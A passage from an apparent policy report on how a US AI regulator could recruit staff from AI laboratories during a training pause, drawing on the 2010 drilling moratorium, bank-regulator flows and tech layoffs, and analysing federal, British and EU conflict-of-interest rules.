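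Faster hiring and looser citizenship rules would add few staff on their own when so few people apply. If CAISSI could hire every willing person in the high six-month case, whatever their nationality, it would gain 17 people instead of 2. Paid leave with continued vesting would add far more. The earlier guess was that 140 to 350 people might take it. If they all applied at the start for posts that need no clearance, and the same shares were eligible and found posts, about 30 to 105 would start work within the six months.

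CAISSI could not afford the larger numbers on its present budget unless the laboratories kept paying the salaries.

Britain could hire some of the people CAISI must refuse. In the high 24-month case, about 100 willing staff are not US citizens. If UK AISI had the posts and hired them at the same rate, about 43 would start there, provided they were willing to live in Britain and the work needed no vetting that depends on past residence.

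## What idled staff did in earlier halts and slumps

The estimate that CAISSI might gain between 0 and 65 people from a pause depends on guesses about how laboratories and their staff would behave. Three US episodes provide a rough check: the halt to deepwater drilling in 2010, the slumps in banking between 1988 and 2013, and the technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023. In each, an industry lost work while government agencies were looking for people with similar skills. No agency seems to have counted how many of its recruits came from idled staff, so the records give upper limits at best.

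### Drilling crews in 2010

The drilling halt is the closest precedent for a frontier pause. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, and on 28 May the Department of the Interior suspended most new deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order in June, and in July the department issued a revised one lasting until 30 November. Neither order applied to the 591 deepwater wells already producing, so companies could keep selling oil from them, much as laboratories could keep selling their existing models during a pause.

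In *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), a federal interagency team counted 46 deepwater rigs in the Gulf before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, with about 9,700 people working on them. On average, 31 of the rigs stopped work during the moratorium. The team assumed 233 workers per affected rig, which would leave about 7,200 people without their usual work, close to the higher guess of 6,900 idled staff at the three laboratories.

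Employers kept most of these people. The team estimated that about 2,000 rig workers lost their jobs or left the Gulf. That overstates how many a regulator could have hired, because it includes everyone on the four rigs that moved elsewhere, about 930 people, many of whom probably kept their jobs and went with the rig. The other 1,000 or so made up about a sixth of the crews on the rigs that stayed. That share is about three times the 5% assumed earlier for laboratories in a six-month pause, although some of the 1,000 had only moved to another region with the same employer.

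Firms told the team that rehiring or replacing such specialised people in the near future would be expensive, and that many of them could do maintenance and upgrades in the meantime. Drilling contractors could also keep paying their crews because oil companies, which usually lease rigs from them on long terms, had to go on paying for idle rigs. Laboratories would have to pay their idle staff themselves.

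The firms admitted that they could not keep this up in a longer moratorium and were waiting to see what happened. The team expected smaller suppliers to lose more jobs than the large companies, as Boeing's supplier did when 737 MAX production stopped.

The evidence is reasonably good, but it comes from the administration that imposed the moratorium, which had an interest in the findings. The team relied on confidential conversations with companies that knew about more than half of the large floating rigs and their crews. API's *New Study* (2010), from the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby group, publicised the economist Joseph Mason's estimate that the Gulf region would lose 19,536 jobs, against the team's 8,000 to 12,000. Mason also criticised the team for not disclosing its survey methods. But both totals include jobs at suppliers, shops and other businesses, which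 matter less here than the rig crews. Benefit claims support the team's account of the crews. By mid-September only 820 people in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas were claiming unemployment benefit and blaming the moratorium, though self-employed workers could not claim.

### What the offshore regulator could offer

The government wanted to hire engineers and inspectors, but started recruiting too late to reach idle crews. BOEMRE, as the Interior Department's offshore regulator was then called, began a recruiting tour on 26 October 2010, two weeks after the department had lifted the moratorium. The tour visited five universities in Louisiana and Texas to recruit students. According to the department's *Salazar, Bromwich Encouraged by Progress of Operators* (2010), it brought in 555 applications for about 60 permanent posts and 20 summer internships. In late November, Congress had still not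 approved the money for another 24 permit staff.

Oil & Gas Journal's *Bromwich plans to continue frequent industry meetings* reported that the regulator was also approaching retired engineers. The regulator required inspectors to recuse themselves from inspecting a former employer's facilities, so someone who came straight from a drilling company would have been less useful at first.

GAO's *Interior Has Begun to Address Hiring and Retention Challenges* (2014) reports how many people the offshore regulator and its two successor bureaus hired in these years. The moratorium fell almost entirely in fiscal year 2010, which ended on 30 September.

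| Fiscal year | Petroleum engineers hired | Inspectors hired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| 2011 | 18 | 28 | 46 |
| 2012 | 21 | 21 | 42 |

Hiring nearly tripled, but only after the drilling companies could put their crews back to work. In 2009 the department took an average of 190 days to hire someone. At that speed, if the regulator had asked to fill a job on the first day of the moratorium, the new employee would have started in early December, about seven weeks after the moratorium ended.

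Even if all 46 people hired in 2011 had come from idle rigs, they would have been 0.6% of the 7,200 idled workers. The true share must be much lower, because the main recruiting drive targeted universities. Some later recruits did come from industry. A manager told GAO that these recruits no longer wanted long periods away from their families. Oil companies often keep staff offshore for two weeks at a time, while inspectors rarely spend more than five nights there. An AI regulator could make a similar offer to engineers tired of laboratory hours, though a pause might shorten those hours anyway.

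Pay was a constant obstacle to hiring. In one North Dakota office that oversaw drilling on land, officials said industry paid entry-level engineers at least twice what the government paid mid-level ones. Applicants for inspector posts could earn 60% to 70% more in industry. The department asked for higher pay scales for its Gulf engineers and geologists in February 2011, but the Office of Personnel Management at first refused because of a federal pay freeze. Congress then approved a 25% increase in basic pay, which took effect in April 2012, two years after the explosion. The department could have paid recruitment bonuses in the meantime, but the offshore bureaus gave only three to the 105 engineers and inspectors they hired between 2010 and 2012. Some candidates turned down offers that included a bonus or similar payment.

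A few recruits still made a large difference. GAO estimated that 14 more inspectors gave the offshore bureau enough capacity to visit all or nearly all of the Gulf's production facilities once a year.

The department did better at hiring a few years later, when the oil industry cut its own hiring. In GAO's *Interior Has Taken Steps to Address Staff Hiring, Retention, and Training* (2016), officials said that the downturn and higher government pay had probably both helped them fill vacancies. One of the two offshore bureaus reported in May 2015 that it was fully staffed. By then the department was paying some staff up to 35% above basic pay, and two of its bureaus had raised the number of people receiving retention payments from 14 to 346 in two years. Nobody evaluated these measures, so the effect of the pay can't be separated from that of the downturn. But the contrast with 2010 suggests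 that an industry slump with no known end helps a regulator more than a halt with a fixed end date.

The officials expected to lose people again when oil companies resumed hiring. They said it took 12 to 18 months to recruit, train and certify a junior engineer or inspector, so a regulator could easily lose its recruits soon after they became useful.

### Bank regulators in good times and bad

Banking provides much better data on movement in both directions. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the CVs of about 34,000 people from a large professional networking website and followed their jobs year by year from 1988 to 2013. Each person had worked at some point for an American bank regulator, which could be the Federal Reserve, one of three other federal agencies (one has since closed) or a state banking department.

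They gave each person a score for each year. The score was 1 if the person had moved from a private job to a regulator, −1 if the person had moved the other way, and 0 otherwise. They then estimated how the scores changed in recessions, using an equation that can be written as

score = b₀ × recession this year + b₁ × recession last year + person's own average + time trend + error

The person's own average removes lasting differences between people. The time trend helps correct for missing data, since people who retired long ago rarely post a CV. The estimates of b₀ and b₁ average 0.02, so around a recession the net rate of movement into regulation rose by about two percentage points a year, which is large compared with the sample's average net rate of 2.1%.

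The economists estimated separately how much of the increase came from more people joining and how much from fewer people leaving. Between 1988 and 2006, recessions raised the yearly rate of joining by 0.15 percentage points and lowered the rate of leaving by 1.35 points, so fewer departures explain about 90% of the effect. Outside recessions, about 3% to 3.5% of the people in the sample left a regulator for a private job each year, so recessions cut departures by roughly 40%.

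The finding is weaker when the data include the years after 2006. Over the whole period, joining also rose in recessions and became more important after the financial crisis. The economists attribute this mainly to demand, because Congress passed stricter banking rules in 2010 and agencies needed people to apply them. Movement into regulation was also higher in states and years with more bank failures, more bad loans and lower bank profits. It seems that an industry slump mostly helps a regulator keep its staff, and that a large inflow also requires the government to create new posts.

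This implies that, in a pause, keeping the current staff of CAISI and UK AISI would matter at least as much as recruiting. Laboratories hire from both bodies and would probably hire fewer of their staff during a pause. Suppose that a fifth of UK AISI's 100 or so technical staff normally leave each year, which is only a guess, and that a pause cut departures by 40%, as recessions did for bank regulators. The institute would then keep eight more people over a year, more than CAISI would gain from recruitment in a six-month pause on the earlier estimates. To keep them, the institute would have to renew some of its two-year contracts.

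The benefit would be smaller if laboratories kept hiring evaluators for safety work, or if private auditing firms competed for evaluators in their place. It would be close to zero if only one laboratory paused. The oil and gas data suggest that departures depend on local demand. From 2010 to 2012, petroleum engineers left the federal offices with the most drilling applications at a rate of 21.2% a year, compared with 11.4% at the other offices overseeing onshore drilling.

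Recessions don't seem to have much effect on which regulators stay. Those with a master's degree, doctorate or law degree spent about two years less in the job than their colleagues, but recessions affected their movements about as much as everyone else's. Retention has also fallen over time. *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), a summary by the same economists on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that about 88% of those who became regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined two decades later.

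The study has several limits as a guide to a pause:

- The sample contains only people who worked for a regulator at some point, so it can't show what share of laid-off bankers moved to one.
- About 60% of the profiles came from the Federal Reserve, and they cover all kinds of employees, not just bank supervisors.
- The data are yearly, so someone who lost a bank job and spent six months unemployed before joining a regulator appears to have moved directly.
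- Bank regulators are large, established employers that offer long careers, whereas CAISSI is small and has an uncertain budget.

### The technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023

The technology layoffs put far more people on the job market than any AI pause would. More than 1,000 companies laid off over 414,000 people in two years, according to The Hustle's *The government is welcoming laid-off tech workers with open arms*. Many were probably salespeople and recruiters rather than engineers, but the federal government had rarely had a better chance to hire software staff.

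The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large health system for former soldiers, tried hardest to hire laid-off tech workers. Axios' *VA official hopes laid-off tech workers will take on a new mission* (2022) reported in December that the VA had about 1,000 vacancies in areas from cybersecurity to software development. Its recruiters used LinkedIn and other tools to identify about 4,900 people to contact at Amazon, Meta and Twitter. They also simplified the application process and advertised remote work.

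By January 2023 the VA had cut its vacancies to 744. Another 178 people were waiting to start and 361 candidates were at an earlier stage, according to Nextgov's *VA's Initiative to Recruit Laid Off Tech Workers is Paying Off* (2023). A VA official credited the recruiting drive, but that began only in late 2022. Federal hiring takes about a hundred days, so many of the people who filled the first 256 posts had probably applied before the drive started.

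The Hustle, citing *WIRED*, later reported that the VA had hired more than 1,000 technology workers over a year and that its average technology salary had risen by $18,000. Federal News Network's *VA expects new pay model for federal IT workforce* had reported that officials were counting on a new pay scale to fill the posts. None of these accounts gives the number of recruits who had been laid off. If all of them had been, they would have made up only about 0.25% of the people who lost their jobs.

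Other agencies ran "Tech to Gov" job fairs from October 2023. *Tech 2 Gov Hires*, an article by the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, describes the results for GSA's technology unit. Together with other agencies, the unit reviewed thousands of qualified applicants, held just over 100 interviews and selected 62 people, of whom 40 were new to the unit. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than about 3% of the qualified applicants were selected. The article profiles four recruits: a former product manager at Disney and several travel companies, one person from a news start-up, one from a New York state agency, and one who had already worked for the unit as a contractor. None came from the companies on the VA's list, but four people picked for a publicity article are unlikely to be representative.

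Ordinary technology jobs had no shortage of applicants, and neither did the offshore regulator's 80 places or Tech Force. Experienced specialists were harder to attract. In January 2024, Kurt DelBene, the VA's head of technology, said that one of the biggest obstacles was convincing skilled people that the department was a good place to work. Federal Times' *VA hopes to convince tech workers that public service matters* (2024) also quoted Charles Worthington, the VA's chief technology officer, who complained that the technology industry had no tradition of public service. Many of the best young lawyers work for a federal judge for a year or so, but Worthington could think of nothing equivalent for a senior software engineer.

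The table compares the three cases, with the drilling and technology shares as upper limits.

| Case | People who lost their usual work | Government hires | Largest share that could have moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | about 7,200 | 46 offshore engineers and inspectors in the next fiscal year | 0.6% |
| Banking, 1988 to 2013 | not known | not comparable | cannot be calculated |
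| Technology layoffs, 2022 and 2023 | more than 414,000 | more than 1,000 at the VA | about 0.25% |

The earlier estimates for CAISSI are at most 0.03% of idled staff in a six-month pause and between 0.07% and 0.9% over two years. The two limits from past cases fall within the two-year range, but each covers only one employer, and other agencies also hired some of the people who lost their jobs. Still, the limits make it hard to believe that a pause would send even 5% of idled staff to a regulator without some new arrangement, such as paid leave.

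### Whether people recruited in a slump do better work

Even a small number of recruits could be worth having if a slump brought in unusually good ones. The best evidence comes from schools. *Weak Markets, Strong Teachers* (Nagler, Piopiunik and West, 2020) uses data on about 33,000 teachers in Florida's public schools to compare those who started their careers in recessions with those who started at other times. It measures each teacher by how much pupils' test scores improved beyond what their earlier results and background would predict.

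Teachers recruited in recessions were better at raising maths scores, by about a tenth of a standard deviation of teacher performance, and the gain in reading was about half as large. The difference was greatest among the most effective teachers, and the economists found that it was not caused by weaker recession recruits leaving sooner. Their explanation is that more able people choose teaching when other jobs are scarce. By the same reasoning, a regulator that normally loses its best candidates to laboratories might get some of them in a slump.

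But the teachers were choosing a career, and many stayed in it after the economy recovered. Laboratory staff who joined a regulator during a pause would mostly expect to return to a laboratory. The pay gap between teaching and other graduate jobs is also small compared with the gap between a laboratory and CAISSI, so a recession can close a much larger share of it.

Laboratories would try hardest to keep their best researchers, and any layoffs would probably start with the people they valued least. A regulator that hired mainly from those layoffs could end up with weaker staff than its usual recruits, who chose the work while they had other offers. People who chose to leave the laboratories, or who asked for temporary leave, would be a better group to recruit from.

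### How a frontier pause differs

During a pause, the industry would resemble the Gulf in 2010 more than banking in 2008. Laboratories would still be selling their models, so they could afford to keep staff, at least until competitors caught up. A company with large revenue can still cut jobs if it no longer expects to need the people, as Amazon did when it announced 18,000 layoffs in January 2023, but a laboratory would expect to need its researchers again as soon as training resumed.

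The pay gap between AI laboratories and government is much larger than the gap in any of the three cases. An oil company paid inspectors up to 1.7 times as much as the government did, and some candidates refused government jobs even with an extra payment. Anthropic spends more than six times the top General Schedule salary on its average employee. A 25% increase, like the one Congress gave the Gulf engineers, would add about $49,000 to the top General Schedule salary, and the VA's increase was smaller. The limits of 0.6% and 0.25% are therefore probably too high for staff still on a laboratory's payroll, but they may be too low for people who have lost their jobs, particularly in an international pause, when nobody could offer them their old work at their old pay.

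The group of idled staff is also small enough for a regulator to approach each person. The VA's recruiters drew up a list of 4,900 people at three companies, and the three laboratories would have an estimated 2,800 to 6,900 idled staff. CAISI could draw up a similar list and put the people with experience of large training runs at the top. The laboratories also know who these people are, and could easily afford a retention bonus for each of them.

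Whether idled staff leave probably depends most on when their employers expect work to restart. In 2010 the oil companies kept their crews because they had a date to plan for, but they told officials they could not do so for much longer. A pause with no end date would put laboratories in the position those companies feared, unable to keep idle staff. It would be more like the later oil downturn, which officials thought had helped the department fill vacancies.

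Laboratories might be more willing to lend engineers to a regulator if a pause ended only when the regulator had approved each new model than if it ended on a fixed day, because they would want quick decisions. Drillers faced a similar wait after the Gulf moratorium ended. They still had to meet new safety rules to get a permit, and the drilling regulator approved no new deepwater well of the suspended kind until the end of February 2011. It had moved about 20 staff to permit work and was short of money to hire more. Its director pointed out that the companies wanted quick decisions and so would benefit if it had enough staff.

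## Leave of absence, company shares and conflict-of-interest law

A laboratory could lend engineers to a regulator by giving them leave. The government would pay them a normal federal salary, and their unvested shares would keep vesting on schedule. For the researcher in the earlier pay example, this lowers the amount the government work must be worth to them from $2.6 million to $0.6 million over two years. If the laboratory could also keep paying the researcher's salary, the pay gap would disappear.

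Three federal criminal laws limit such arrangements. Section 209 restricts who may pay a civil servant, section 208 keeps civil servants away from decisions that affect their own finances, and section 207 restricts what they may do after they leave.

### Who may pay a government employee

Section 209 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for a federal employee to receive a salary, or any addition to one, from outside the government as compensation for government work, and for anyone to pay it. OpenAI therefore could not top up the salary of an engineer who worked full time at CAISI.

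The ban does not cover SGEs, whom an agency expects to work at most 130 days a year, or people who work for the government without pay. It also exempts company staff assigned to agencies under a 2002 technology exchange programme, but the power to start new assignments seems to have lapsed in 2007. The Pentagon has its own newer exchange programme, but the Commerce Department would probably need a new law to create one for CAISI.

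Shares are harder to classify than salary, because RSUs that vest during government service could look like payment for it.

### The Justice Department's opinion

OPM wanted managers from technology companies to join Tech Force on unpaid leave, so it needed to know whether their company shares could keep vesting while they worked for the government. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice binds the executive branch, concluded on 3 March in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) that shares awarded before government service generally can.

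The lawyers considered an imaginary "Company A", a large listed technology firm. In December 2024 it awards an employee RSUs that vest in equal quarterly instalments over three years, as long as the employee stays with the company. In January 2026 the employee takes a year's unpaid leave to work for an agency. Four of the twelve instalments vest during the leave.

The legal test was whether there was an "intentional, direct link" between the shares and the government work. The lawyers applied six factors from their office's earlier opinions:

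1. Whether the agency and the company have substantial dealings.
2. Whether the employee can influence the government for the company.
3. Whether the company has said that it is paying for government service.
4. Whether the circumstances point to some other motive.
5. Whether people outside government would receive the same payments.
6. Whether the company distributes the payments on a basis unrelated to government service.

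The most important fact was that Company A had fixed the amount and timing of the shares before anyone discussed a government job. It would also deliver them on the same schedule to someone on parental leave. The lawyers saw the shares as a reward for past work and a reason to return to the company.

The lawyers said a company should not give staff in government better benefits, such as longer health insurance, than staff on comparable leave. New share awards during government service could create an illegal link to that service, so an employee on a long leave might miss the awards colleagues receive. The lawyers also advised companies to make any discretionary awards before nominating people for Tech Force.

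A pause could make the equal-treatment condition easier to meet. If a laboratory gave hundreds of idled staff leave with continued vesting, whatever they did with the time, those who joined a regulator would receive no special benefit. A scheme open only to people joining CAISSI would be much riskier.

But the facts in the opinion do not fit a regulator well. OPM described Tech Force recruits as GS-14 staff who would work on separate technology projects and make no policy. The lawyers warned that a large contract between a company and a small agency could be a problem. CAISI is small, and much of its work is with the laboratories. The lawyers also did not consider start-ups, whose share plans vary more, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would count as one while its shares remain unlisted.

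At OPM's request, the opinion also assumes that participants would take no part in any matter affecting their company. It therefore doesn't settle whether this kind of recusal would work.

### The case for the arrangement and the objections to it

OPM's director, Kupor (2026), argued in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* that the old uncertainty was keeping out nearly everyone the government wanted from the private sector. He wrote that most of these people have deferred pay, which would be unworkable to forfeit and complex to restructure. He also thought the government should stop making people choose between a federal career and a private one. The opinion's reasoning is not limited to technology companies, and he promised more exchange programmes based on it. In November, FedScoop reported that he planned further recruiting drives for individual departments.

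Kupor told Rogelberg (2026), in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*, that "some modicum of risk" was worth taking if OPM could contain it. He also said that OPM would not let a former company employee make a procurement decision. That safeguard suits a programme that mostly builds and updates government software, but a regulator's sensitive decisions are different, such as whether a model is safe or whether a laboratory has secretly resumed training.

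Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* reports that ethics lawyers were sceptical of the arrangement. Michael Fallings, a lawyer who represents public employees, asked which employer a person with two would be more loyal to. Cynthia Brown, of the watchdog group CREW, asked why the government was replacing technologists it had pushed out with people who might still be beholden to a company. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, thought the danger was section 208, which the opinion barely discusses. Recruits who owned AI stock would be advising on AI, which he would not have allowed.

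CREW has since asked OPM's inspector general to investigate Kupor. According to CREW's *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest*, he reported selling between $1.7 million and $3.5 million of shares in Robinhood, a Tech Force partner, in June 2026. The complaint is an allegation about his own holdings, not those of recruits. But CREW also pointed out that nobody had explained what safeguards would apply when Tech Force staff returned to industry.

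Painter's objection matters most for an AI regulator, because its staff would work on the very companies whose shares they held.

### Recusal, sale and waiver

Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code bars federal employees, including special government employees (SGEs), from participating personally and substantially in a particular matter in which they have a financial interest. The law treats the financial interests of an employee's spouse or minor child as the employee's own. It does the same for the interests of any organisation that employs the employee, or with which the employee has arranged or is negotiating a future job.

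An engineer on leave is still an employee of the laboratory, so selling every share would not remove the conflict. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024), the conflict-of-interest rule applies even when the outside position is unpaid. Resigning with a promise of the old job back would not remove the conflict either.

The Office of Government Ethics' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) sets out the detailed rules. A "particular matter" must focus on specific people or companies, or on a small identifiable class of them. A regulation that applies only to meat-packing plants qualifies, but a safety rule for all employers does not. A rule for the handful of companies that train frontier models would almost certainly qualify. The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect, however small,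 on the financial interest.

Employees may ignore listed shares worth up to $15,000 in companies that are parties to the matter, or up to $25,000 in affected companies that are not parties. They may also hold diversified funds. The example researcher's unvested RSUs are worth $4 million, so the researcher would have to choose among three other options.

**Recusal** needs little paperwork. The employee tells a supervisor and stays out of the matter.

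**Selling the shares** removes the employee's personal interest in the company. If the agency directs the sale, the employee may be able to defer tax on the gain, provided the ethics office first issues a certificate and the employee reinvests the proceeds in government bonds or diversified funds. The tax on a $20 million gain would be $4 million at the top federal rate of 20%, so deferral could appeal to early Anthropic staff. Special government employees (SGEs) do not qualify for it. Nobody can sell unvested restricted stock units (RSUs), and Anthropic's staff can sell their vested shares only in stages.

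A waiver requires the official who appoints the employee to decide in writing that the employee's financial interest is not substantial enough to affect their work. That would be hard to justify for someone whose shares are worth twenty times their government salary.

### An OpenAI engineer and a rival's model

Suppose an OpenAI engineer takes leave to join CAISI during a pause. Anthropic finished training a model before the pause and wants to release it, and a CAISI manager asks the engineer to assess whether the model is safe.

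If the assessment feeds into a decision about Anthropic's model, it is a particular matter. OpenAI isn't a party to it but could gain customers if the government delayed the release. In a similar example from the Office of Government Ethics, a member of a drug advisory committee owns $20,000 of shares in the maker of the only lung cancer drug similar to the one under review. The member may take part only because the holding is below the $25,000 limit. The OpenAI engineer's holding is probably far above that limit, and the exemption doesn't cover unlisted shares. OpenAI's own interest also counts against the engineer, who would therefore have to refuse the assignment or get a waiver.

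Conflict-of-interest law bars staff from a matter only if its effect on OpenAI does not depend on a chain of speculative events. CAISSI now tests models by agreement and cannot block a release, so an ethics official might reasonably decide that a voluntary test has no predictable effect on OpenAI's revenue. That would be hard to argue under the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before release. Laboratory staff on leave can therefore do less of a regulator's core work as its power over the laboratories grows.

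| The engineer's position | Assess an OpenAI model | Assess a rival's model | Write rules for all laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| On leave, shares vesting | No | Probably not | No |
| Resigned, keeps many vested shares | No | Probably not | No |
| Resigned, sold all shares, no job promised | Normally not for a year | Yes | Yes |

### Useful work for recused staff

Recusal is a minor problem for a department with thousands of suppliers, but a much larger one for a regulator of about five frontier laboratories. If an engineer had to avoid only their own company, they could still work on the other four, and the regulator could cover every laboratory by assigning staff to one another's former employers. If rivals count too, as the drug example suggests, the engineer could not assess any of the five. The engineer also could not take part in the decision to end the pause, because it would affect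 all of them.

The engineer could still do other useful work, such as building test software, securing the regulator's computers and teaching permanent inspectors what a large training run looks like in a company's records. An engineer who has run large training runs would also know how a laboratory might hide one. Much of this work is general enough to avoid section 208, at least until the regulator uses a test to set a pass mark that only a few companies have to meet.

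But permanent staff would then have to use the tools, and CAISSI has few permanent staff. The earlier estimate was that 30 to 105 people might join within six months if laboratories offered leave with vesting. On the strict reading of section 208, none of them could inspect a laboratory or decide whether its model was safe.

A lump-sum payment on resignation would avoid most of these problems. Boeing made such payments to five executives who left for government posts in the early 1980s, and in *Crandon v. United States* (1990) the Supreme Court held that the payments did not violate section 209 because Boeing made them before the men became federal employees. A laboratory could likewise pay a departing engineer the value of the shares that would have vested during the pause. An engineer who then sold any vested shares, and had no agreement to return, could assess rivals' models immediately.

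The engineer would normally have to wait longer before assessing the former employer. For one year, officials should normally avoid matters in which a former employer is a party, unless the agency authorises them to take part. This can be extended to two years if the company makes a special payment of more than $10,000 because the person is joining the government. The engineer could still work on the other four laboratories during this time.

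Paying 50 engineers $2 million each would cost a laboratory $100 million, about the same as letting their shares vest, but the laboratory would lose its leverage over them. A laboratory that wanted its researchers back when training resumed would rather offer leave.

### Special Government Employees

SGE status would solve the pay problem, because section 209 does not apply to SGEs. A laboratory could keep paying an engineer's full salary, hand over shares it had already awarded and award new ones. The Justice Department's *Summary of Government Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* (2006) notes that most of the other ethics rules still apply, some less strictly.

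Section 208 applies to SGEs, so an OpenAI engineer serving as one would have the same trouble assessing Anthropic's model. SGEs on official advisory committees can get a waiver more easily, because it requires only that the need for their services outweigh the potential conflict. This waiver could let laboratory staff advise a regulator on its testing methods, but it does not cover SGEs who work as inspectors.

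The time limit is a separate obstacle. The limit of 130 working days a year equals 26 five-day weeks, so an engineer could work full time through a six-month pause. Over a 24-month pause, the engineer could work 260 days, about half of the working days. The agency also has to estimate the length of service when it makes the appointment. If it expects an engineer to work full time for two years, the engineer is an ordinary employee from the first day and cannot take the laboratory's salary.

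Section 209 also exempts people who work for the government without pay, and they can serve for longer. In the 1980s, under an Executive Exchange Program, companies nominated employees for one-year terms in government and kept paying them, which the Justice Department approved in 1986. But an agency generally cannot let people waive a salary that Congress has fixed, as it has for the General Schedule. CAISI would therefore need a suitable hiring authority to fill full-time posts with unpaid staff.

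### Returning to the laboratory

Section 207 would not stop an engineer from going back to OpenAI after the pause. According to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*, federal law bars former officials from representing private clients in matters they handled in office, and senior officials also face a "cooling-off" period. An engineer who had tested an Anthropic model for the government could return to training models at OpenAI the day after leaving government, but could never argue to the government on OpenAI's behalf about that test.

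The one-year cooling-off period stops senior officials from contacting their old agency to influence it on someone else's behalf. According to OpenJurist's *18 USC 207*, it doesn't apply to SGEs who served fewer than 60 days in their last year. Seniority depends partly on basic pay, and the threshold is about $197,000 in 2026. A recruit on the $292,300 salary in the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would be above that and so face the restriction, though it would matter little to a researcher who never deals with officials.

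Returning staff would also know a lot about competitors. Federal law makes it a crime for them to reveal trade secrets they learned in office, but it is hard to prove that a researcher chose an experiment because of something they saw at a rival.

### The dollar-a-year men and Detachment 201

The US government has used officials on company pay before. From 1941 the Office of Production Management, which coordinated arms production, recruited executives who took a token salary of a dollar a year while their companies kept paying them. By January 1942 it had about 250 of them, plus some 600 people who served without pay. It needed people who knew how to run steel mills and car factories, and few of them would have come for a civil servant's salary.

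A Senate committee under Harry Truman criticised the practice in its first annual report that month. The committee was less worried about bribery than about people on a company's payroll seeing problems as that company saw them, favouring the large firms they knew and learning early where contracts were going. Rules already kept these executives out of decisions about their own companies, so the committee was in effect objecting that recusal was not enough.

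Donald Nelson, who headed the new War Production Board, told the committee that he could not find enough qualified people at government salaries. Many executives had mortgages and other commitments that depended on their company pay. The committee still disliked the arrangement but left the decision to him, and dollar-a-year men served for the rest of the war.

Nelson's argument would apply to laboratory engineers too, but the conflict of interest would be worse in a frontier pause. The war agencies wanted companies to produce as much as possible, and the companies were usually happy to. A regulator enforcing a pause would stop the laboratories from doing what they most wanted to do.

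The closest recent equivalent is Detachment 201, a US Army Reserve unit that commissions technology executives as lieutenant colonels to advise senior officers on AI and modernisation. *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit had seven members after three more joined in June 2026. The first group, commissioned a year earlier, included the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta, and Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer. Critics worry that members are advising a customer that has billions of dollars in contracts with their companies.

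Reserve officers serve part time, so they can keep their company jobs. While they are on active duty only for training, the law treats them as special government employees (SGEs), and their companies can continue to pay them. A reserve corps for AI could work the same way and would suit senior people who could spare a few weeks a year. But Detachment 201's members give general advice, and a pause would need people to inspect particular companies week after week.

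### British and EU rules

British rules are looser about pay. A person seconded to the civil service normally remains an employee of the lending company, which can keep paying them, and the department may reimburse some or all of the cost. A Google DeepMind engineer seconded to UK AISI could therefore stay on full pay.

British civil servants must declare any shares that their official position could help them profit from, and must stay out of decisions that could affect the value of their investments. Their department can order them to sell. When Ian Hogarth, an investor, took over the Frontier AI Taskforce, he agreed to give up his personal holdings in companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The department can decide each case itself, whereas an American official who broke conflict-of-interest rules could face prosecution.

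The EU's rules are stricter. AI Office staff may not keep an interest in a company under the Commission's authority if the interest is large enough to impair their independence. They also need permission to accept outside payments, except those for work they did before joining. That exception resembles the Justice Department's reasoning about RSUs, but the rule on holdings could still force an engineer to give up their shares.

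| Question | United States | Britain | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the laboratory keep paying a salary? | Only to SGEs and unpaid staff | Yes, on secondment | No, because seconded experts normally cannot come from companies |
| Can staff keep laboratory shares? | Yes, but they must recuse themselves above small limits | Only if the department agrees | Not if the holding could impair their independence |
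| Can they return to the laboratory? | Yes, but they may not represent it in matters they handled | Usually, if they came on secondment | They must notify the Commission for two years, and it can object |

Secondment would therefore be easiest in Britain, where conflicts of interest are also less serious because UK AISI cannot punish companies or block a release. But the institute relies on laboratories to share models voluntarily before release. OpenAI might refuse to give an unreleased model to a team that included a DeepMind employee, and the institute would then have to keep that person away from OpenAI's models or lose access to them.

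## How temporary staff from laboratories affect a regulator's independence

Conflict-of-interest law covers shares, salaries and promised jobs, but an engineer could resign from OpenAI, sell every share, join CAISSI with no agreement to return, and still treat former colleagues leniently. The same engineer might also be the only person at CAISSI who could tell that a laboratory was hiding a training run.

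Even a few dozen recruits would change such a small unit. If laboratories offered leave with vesting, the earlier estimate was that 30 to 105 people might start within six months. CAISSI's $10 million budget probably supports fewer than 50 employees, so 30 arrivals would make up more than a third of the staff. They could affect the unit in several ways:

- They may feel loyal to a former employer and to friends who still work there.
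- They may hope to go back, and so avoid annoying the people who would rehire them.
- They may share the laboratories' assumptions, for example that a certain experiment is too small to count as training, without meaning to do anyone a favour.
- They know how engineers could disguise a training run, so they can help to catch one.
- They can check what companies tell the regulator, which otherwise has to take much of it on trust.
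- They take their knowledge with them when the pause ends.

Most research on the revolving door concerns officials who hope for a job in industry. Fewer studies cover officials who arrive from industry, as laboratory staff would at the start of a pause.

### Two theories of the revolving door

According to capture theory, officials treat companies gently, even without a deal, because those companies might hire them. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models regulators and firms that learn from past behaviour and industry norms what each can gain from the other. The two sides never state an agreement, so ordinary anti-corruption rules cannot detect one.

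The rival theory, which economists call the human capital hypothesis, is that companies hire former officials for their expertise. Officials then have a reason to master the rules and earn a reputation for tough, competent work. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) discusses a less flattering version, in which officials make rules complicated to raise the value of people who understand them.

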